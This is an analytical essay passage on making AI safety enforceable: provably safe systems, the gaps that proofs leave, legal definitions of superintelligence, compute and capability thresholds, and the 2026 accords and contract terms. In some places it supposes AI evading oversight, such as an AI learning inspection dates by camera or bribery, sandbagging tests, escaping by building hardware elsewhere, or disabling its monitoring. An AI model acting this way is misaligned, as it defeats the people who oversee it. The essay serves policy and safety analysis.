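The proof assumes that the sender picks the key at random, keeps it secret and never reuses it. If two messages share a key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages, which is often enough to work out both. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate key pages. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An AI that correctly guessed the message was ATTACK could replace QXPLZW with TIBPKP, which the receiver would read as DEFEND. Cryptographers can make such forgeries as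 unlikely as they wish by adding a check code with its own secret key, however much computing power the forger has.

Almost all encryption in daily use is weaker in principle. A bank can't give each customer a key as long as all the data they will ever exchange, so it uses short keys and relies on them being hard to find. Physical limits rule out finding a 256-bit key by trying every possibility, but nobody has proved that there is no faster way to find it. The methods strangers use to agree on a key over the internet rely on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers, which a big enough quantum computer could solve. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that these methods are safe, because a cipher needs typical cases to be hard, not just the worst ones.

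People overseeing an AI could use one-time pads to agree on dates for surprise inspections, and the AI could not learn the dates from the messages. But it might learn them through a camera pointed at someone's screen, or by bribing the courier who delivers the keys. The theorem covers only the secrecy of the messages, and a capable opponent would attack the other steps in the process.

### Software that carries its own proof

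The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want such guarantees for machines as well as messages. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the "nothing more" half of the limit definition: however intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

Their plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check them by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, a small, trusted program could check a proof with millions of steps that an untrusted AI had found, and it would reject a false proof whatever the AI's motives.

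People would first write a specification of what a program must and must not do. An AI would then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification, together called proof-carrying code. Special chips would check the proof and run only programs that passed. Tegmark and Omohundro would put the same kind of check on other machines. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only when given a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

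Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of the verified programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to prove much about. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and other software would extract its method as ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark describes a small example in which a network learned to add numbers and an automated tool wrote Python code that did the same thing. A verification program then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition has a short, exact definition, but it is much less clear how anyone would extract and verify an ability such as diagnosing illness, for which nobody can write down what counts as correct in every case.

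These chips can reject any program that doesn't come with a proof, so the halting problem is not a serious obstacle to the plan. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and finding the proofs. AI systems have since become much better at both, so the plan is more practical now. Progress has been much slower on writing the specification, which they want to leave mainly to people.

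### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a system meets specification *S* if the world behaves like model *M*. For harm to occur anyway, either the model must be wrong in some way that matters or the specification must permit the harm. So

P(harm) ≤ P(*M* is wrong where it matters) + P(*S* permits the harm).

If engineers put these probabilities at 1% and 3%, the risk is at most 4%. But the estimates have to allow for a hostile AI that searches for the errors, and it may look first for a flaw that would hardly ever cause an accident.

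Computer memory is a real example. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that reading one row of a common type of memory chip very rapidly could change bits in neighbouring rows. Security researchers later showed that an attacker could use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take over a computer. The proofs were still valid, but their assumption about memory was wrong for these chips. Tegmark and Omohundro unintentionally give an example of a bad specification when they write that the code preventing unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. Even a lock proven to open only for the correct code would have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

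Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is the gap between model and world. He argues that proofs work on systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the comments under Dickson's post, Omohundro answered that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. He also thinks designers can make systems easy to verify from the beginning instead of trying to verify existing ones.

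Other readers then argued about whether the fundamental laws of physics are enough to predict how water freezes. One wrote that a person who knew only those laws would have no idea how water freezes under high pressure, and that people usually choose their approximations with the help of experiments. Another answered that an impossibly powerful computer could still calculate water's freezing point from the laws alone. Both could be right, since the laws may determine the answer even though nobody can derive it, but a safety proof needs the derivation. This problem matters more than the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. New theories have usually kept the old predictions for everyday objects, so a proof is more likely to fail because it uses an approximation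 that is wrong for a particular chip.

Specifications are harder to get right when a system must affect the outside world. One commenter described a program that sends only innocent-looking requests to a database on someone else's computer but accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. A proof that the program harms nobody would have to cover every flaw in every machine it might contact. It is easy to prove that a program never contacts anything, but such a program is useless for most purposes.

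Safety is even harder to prove in biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for a proof that a piece of DNA is harmless to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A DNA synthesiser could be proven to reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because this only requires comparing strings of letters, but it would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

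In his replies to Dickson's readers, Omohundro describes a more modest goal of protecting computers, codes and hardware so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot, for instance, extract their secret keys. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment underground or in space, where none of these protections apply, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge". His final design requires all AIs to run on a single verified infrastructure, and he expects the danger to be greatest before that infrastructure exists. The plan is therefore much better at securing particular machines against any AI, including a superintelligence, than at guaranteeing that no AI will take over.

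### Laws that mention superintelligence

A law, like a proof, must state exactly what it covers. It also needs a trigger that officials can observe before harm occurs. A definition of superintelligence describes a finished system, so it does little to help an inspector decide whether a company may start training one.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This could mean outperforming each person separately, as in Bostrom's standard, or everyone working together, as in Aguirre's. Signatories could support the statement without agreeing on which it meant, but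 anyone enforcing the prohibition as law would have to choose one.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a few weeks earlier. Under the bill, an AI must have, or easily acquire, all of these characteristics to be an artificial superintelligence:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods on broad objectives.
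- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition is closer to most definitions of AGI than of ASI. The third makes part of the danger a requirement of the definition, so an AI that outperformed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would not qualify.

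These problems have little effect on the bill, because its duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the system counts as superintelligent. They would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Superintelligence appears only in the programme's research tasks, which include advising Congress on whether AI might reach it and proposing responses as drastic as nationalisation. The AGORA database of AI legislation still listed the bill as proposed in early 2026.

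An inspector can check 10²⁶ operations much more easily than intelligence. With 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, training would take at least

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. A project of this size leaves invoices, electricity bills and computer logs, and most of them exist before there is a finished model to test.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would rely much more on the word "superintelligence" itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, counts an AI as a superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has, or could easily acquire, the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing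 or undermining the US government.

Existing models may already meet the first standard, which is lower than Google DeepMind's standard for AGI of median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. A ban on superintelligence could therefore cover products that people use every day. The sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The second standard is a definition by effect, so it would include a narrow system that was dangerous enough, which the Hawley-Blumenthal definition would not. But developers could not safely test whether their AI was able to overthrow the government, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The new agency would have to turn the standard into tests for particular abilities, such as evading shutdown.

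### An accord without a definition

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out commitments for companies that train and deploy "frontier models" but does not define superintelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

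The accord's most concrete commitment is that models should "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Investigators can check computer records for such activity, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not the models were superintelligent. The accord leaves much of the rest to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

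The missing definitions could still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that companies might face claims for deceptive practices if they break these voluntary promises. It also warns that judges or insurers might come to treat the promises as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed them. A judge might then have to decide what counts as a frontier model.

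On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, the new term for now takes its meaning from an existing statute's definition of "artificial intelligence". That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so software that predicts electricity demand is now "super intelligence" in official language. The order explains the change by saying that the government's terminology should reflect "the transformative capabilities of these technologies" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"*, 2026).

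The order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. Its main legal importance may come from its instruction to the president's science adviser to propose, by late November, a statutory definition of "super intelligence", which only Congress could adopt. If Congress kept the present meaning, any later law restricting "super intelligence" would also restrict spam filters. Trump has also said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

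The US and China had announced talks on AI four days before the accord. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can discuss accidents without agreeing on a name or a definition, but if the two countries wanted to limit superintelligence by treaty, each would need to know what its inspectors should look for in the other's data centres.

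### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem because their agreement limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague to settle a dispute worth billions. The leaked definition instead set a threshold of $100 billion, which press reports described as profits and Keep the Future Human describes as revenue. The difference is large, since a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money.

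Profits are a good trigger for a contract because an accountant can check them, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. A company with no competitors might earn $100 billion from a mediocre model, and a brilliant model sold at cost would never meet the threshold.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft would end. The companies also made the decision less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. A panel can consider evidence that no formula covers, but its members would still need a standard, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows that experts' standards can differ widely.

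The companies reportedly changed the terms again in 2026, so that the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. If so, Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" in September cost Microsoft nothing under that clause. When only money is at stake, a contract can easily replace a disputed milestone with a date, but a safety law can't do the same because nobody knows when a dangerous system will exist.

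### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid the terms AGI and superintelligence and instead set thresholds for particular abilities. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Models at the level below, High, need safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, which matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

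Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help expert teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Both thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what people could do without it. In a hypothetical trial, 4% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task using only the internet, and 12% complete it with the model's help. The model triples their success rate, but most still fail, so someone has to judge whether the help is "significant".

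The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for training computation, one-tenth as high as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

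| Threshold | What it catches that a definition of ASI would not | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | An expert hacker with no other outstanding ability | An AI that gains power by persuasion or lawful business |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | A model that only answers questions but helps novices make known weapons | Dangers that need no human attacker |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A model that helps experts invent weapons but can't act by itself | The same dangers, and weapons of other kinds |
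| The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Large models that nobody has tested yet | Small, efficient models, and abilities added after training |

The omissions in the last row will become more important as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to produce a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, below the Senate bill's threshold, and 7.4 × 10²⁴ two years after that, below the EU's. The US Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition under the bill, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Training computation also doesn't measure what is done with a model after training. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness, and a company that runs a thousand cooperating copies of a model has done no more training than one that runs a single copy.

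Tests of particular abilities avoid this problem, since the tester can include the harness and the copies. However, the companies write most of these tests, run them and judge the results. Business Standard mentions this as one reason for the outside evaluators in the White House accord. A capable model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which wouldn't affect an accountant's records of computing time. The two kinds of threshold therefore work best in sequence. A developer that used a lot of computation would have to submit its model to tests, and the results would determine what the developer may do with it.

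### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

The best definition for a job depends on which mistakes do the most harm. For an engineer designing the lock on a missile silo, overestimating the opponent wastes some money, while underestimating it could destroy a city. The limit definition suits this job because no AI can exceed it. But it helps only where a safeguard can rely on something physically impossible. If a guard might accept a bribe, assuming an opponent at the limits of physics leads only to the conclusion that every safeguard will fail. The engineer does better to assume a specific opponent, such as an AI with $10 million and the skill of the most skilled swindlers on record, and require two guards who don't know each other to agree.

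If a criminal law defines ASI in a way that covers a harmless system, an innocent person can go to prison, so people must be able to know in advance whether the law applies to them. None of the definitions of ASI discussed so far makes that possible. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence could instead prohibit the deployment of any AI that fails named tests, for example by copying itself to outside computers or disabling its own monitoring. This ban would miss some dangerous systems, but a court could enforce it.

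A public warning has to make clear what people might lose, but it doesn't need a threshold that a court could apply. People can understand this more directly from "AI that could take control from humanity" than from a comparison with human test scores. Whoever gives the warning then has to offer separate evidence that companies are likely to build such an AI. The Statement on Superintelligence instead defines the systems by comparison with people and lists loss of control and extinction among the possible results. Its readers can accept the definition and still ask why such systems would lead to those results.
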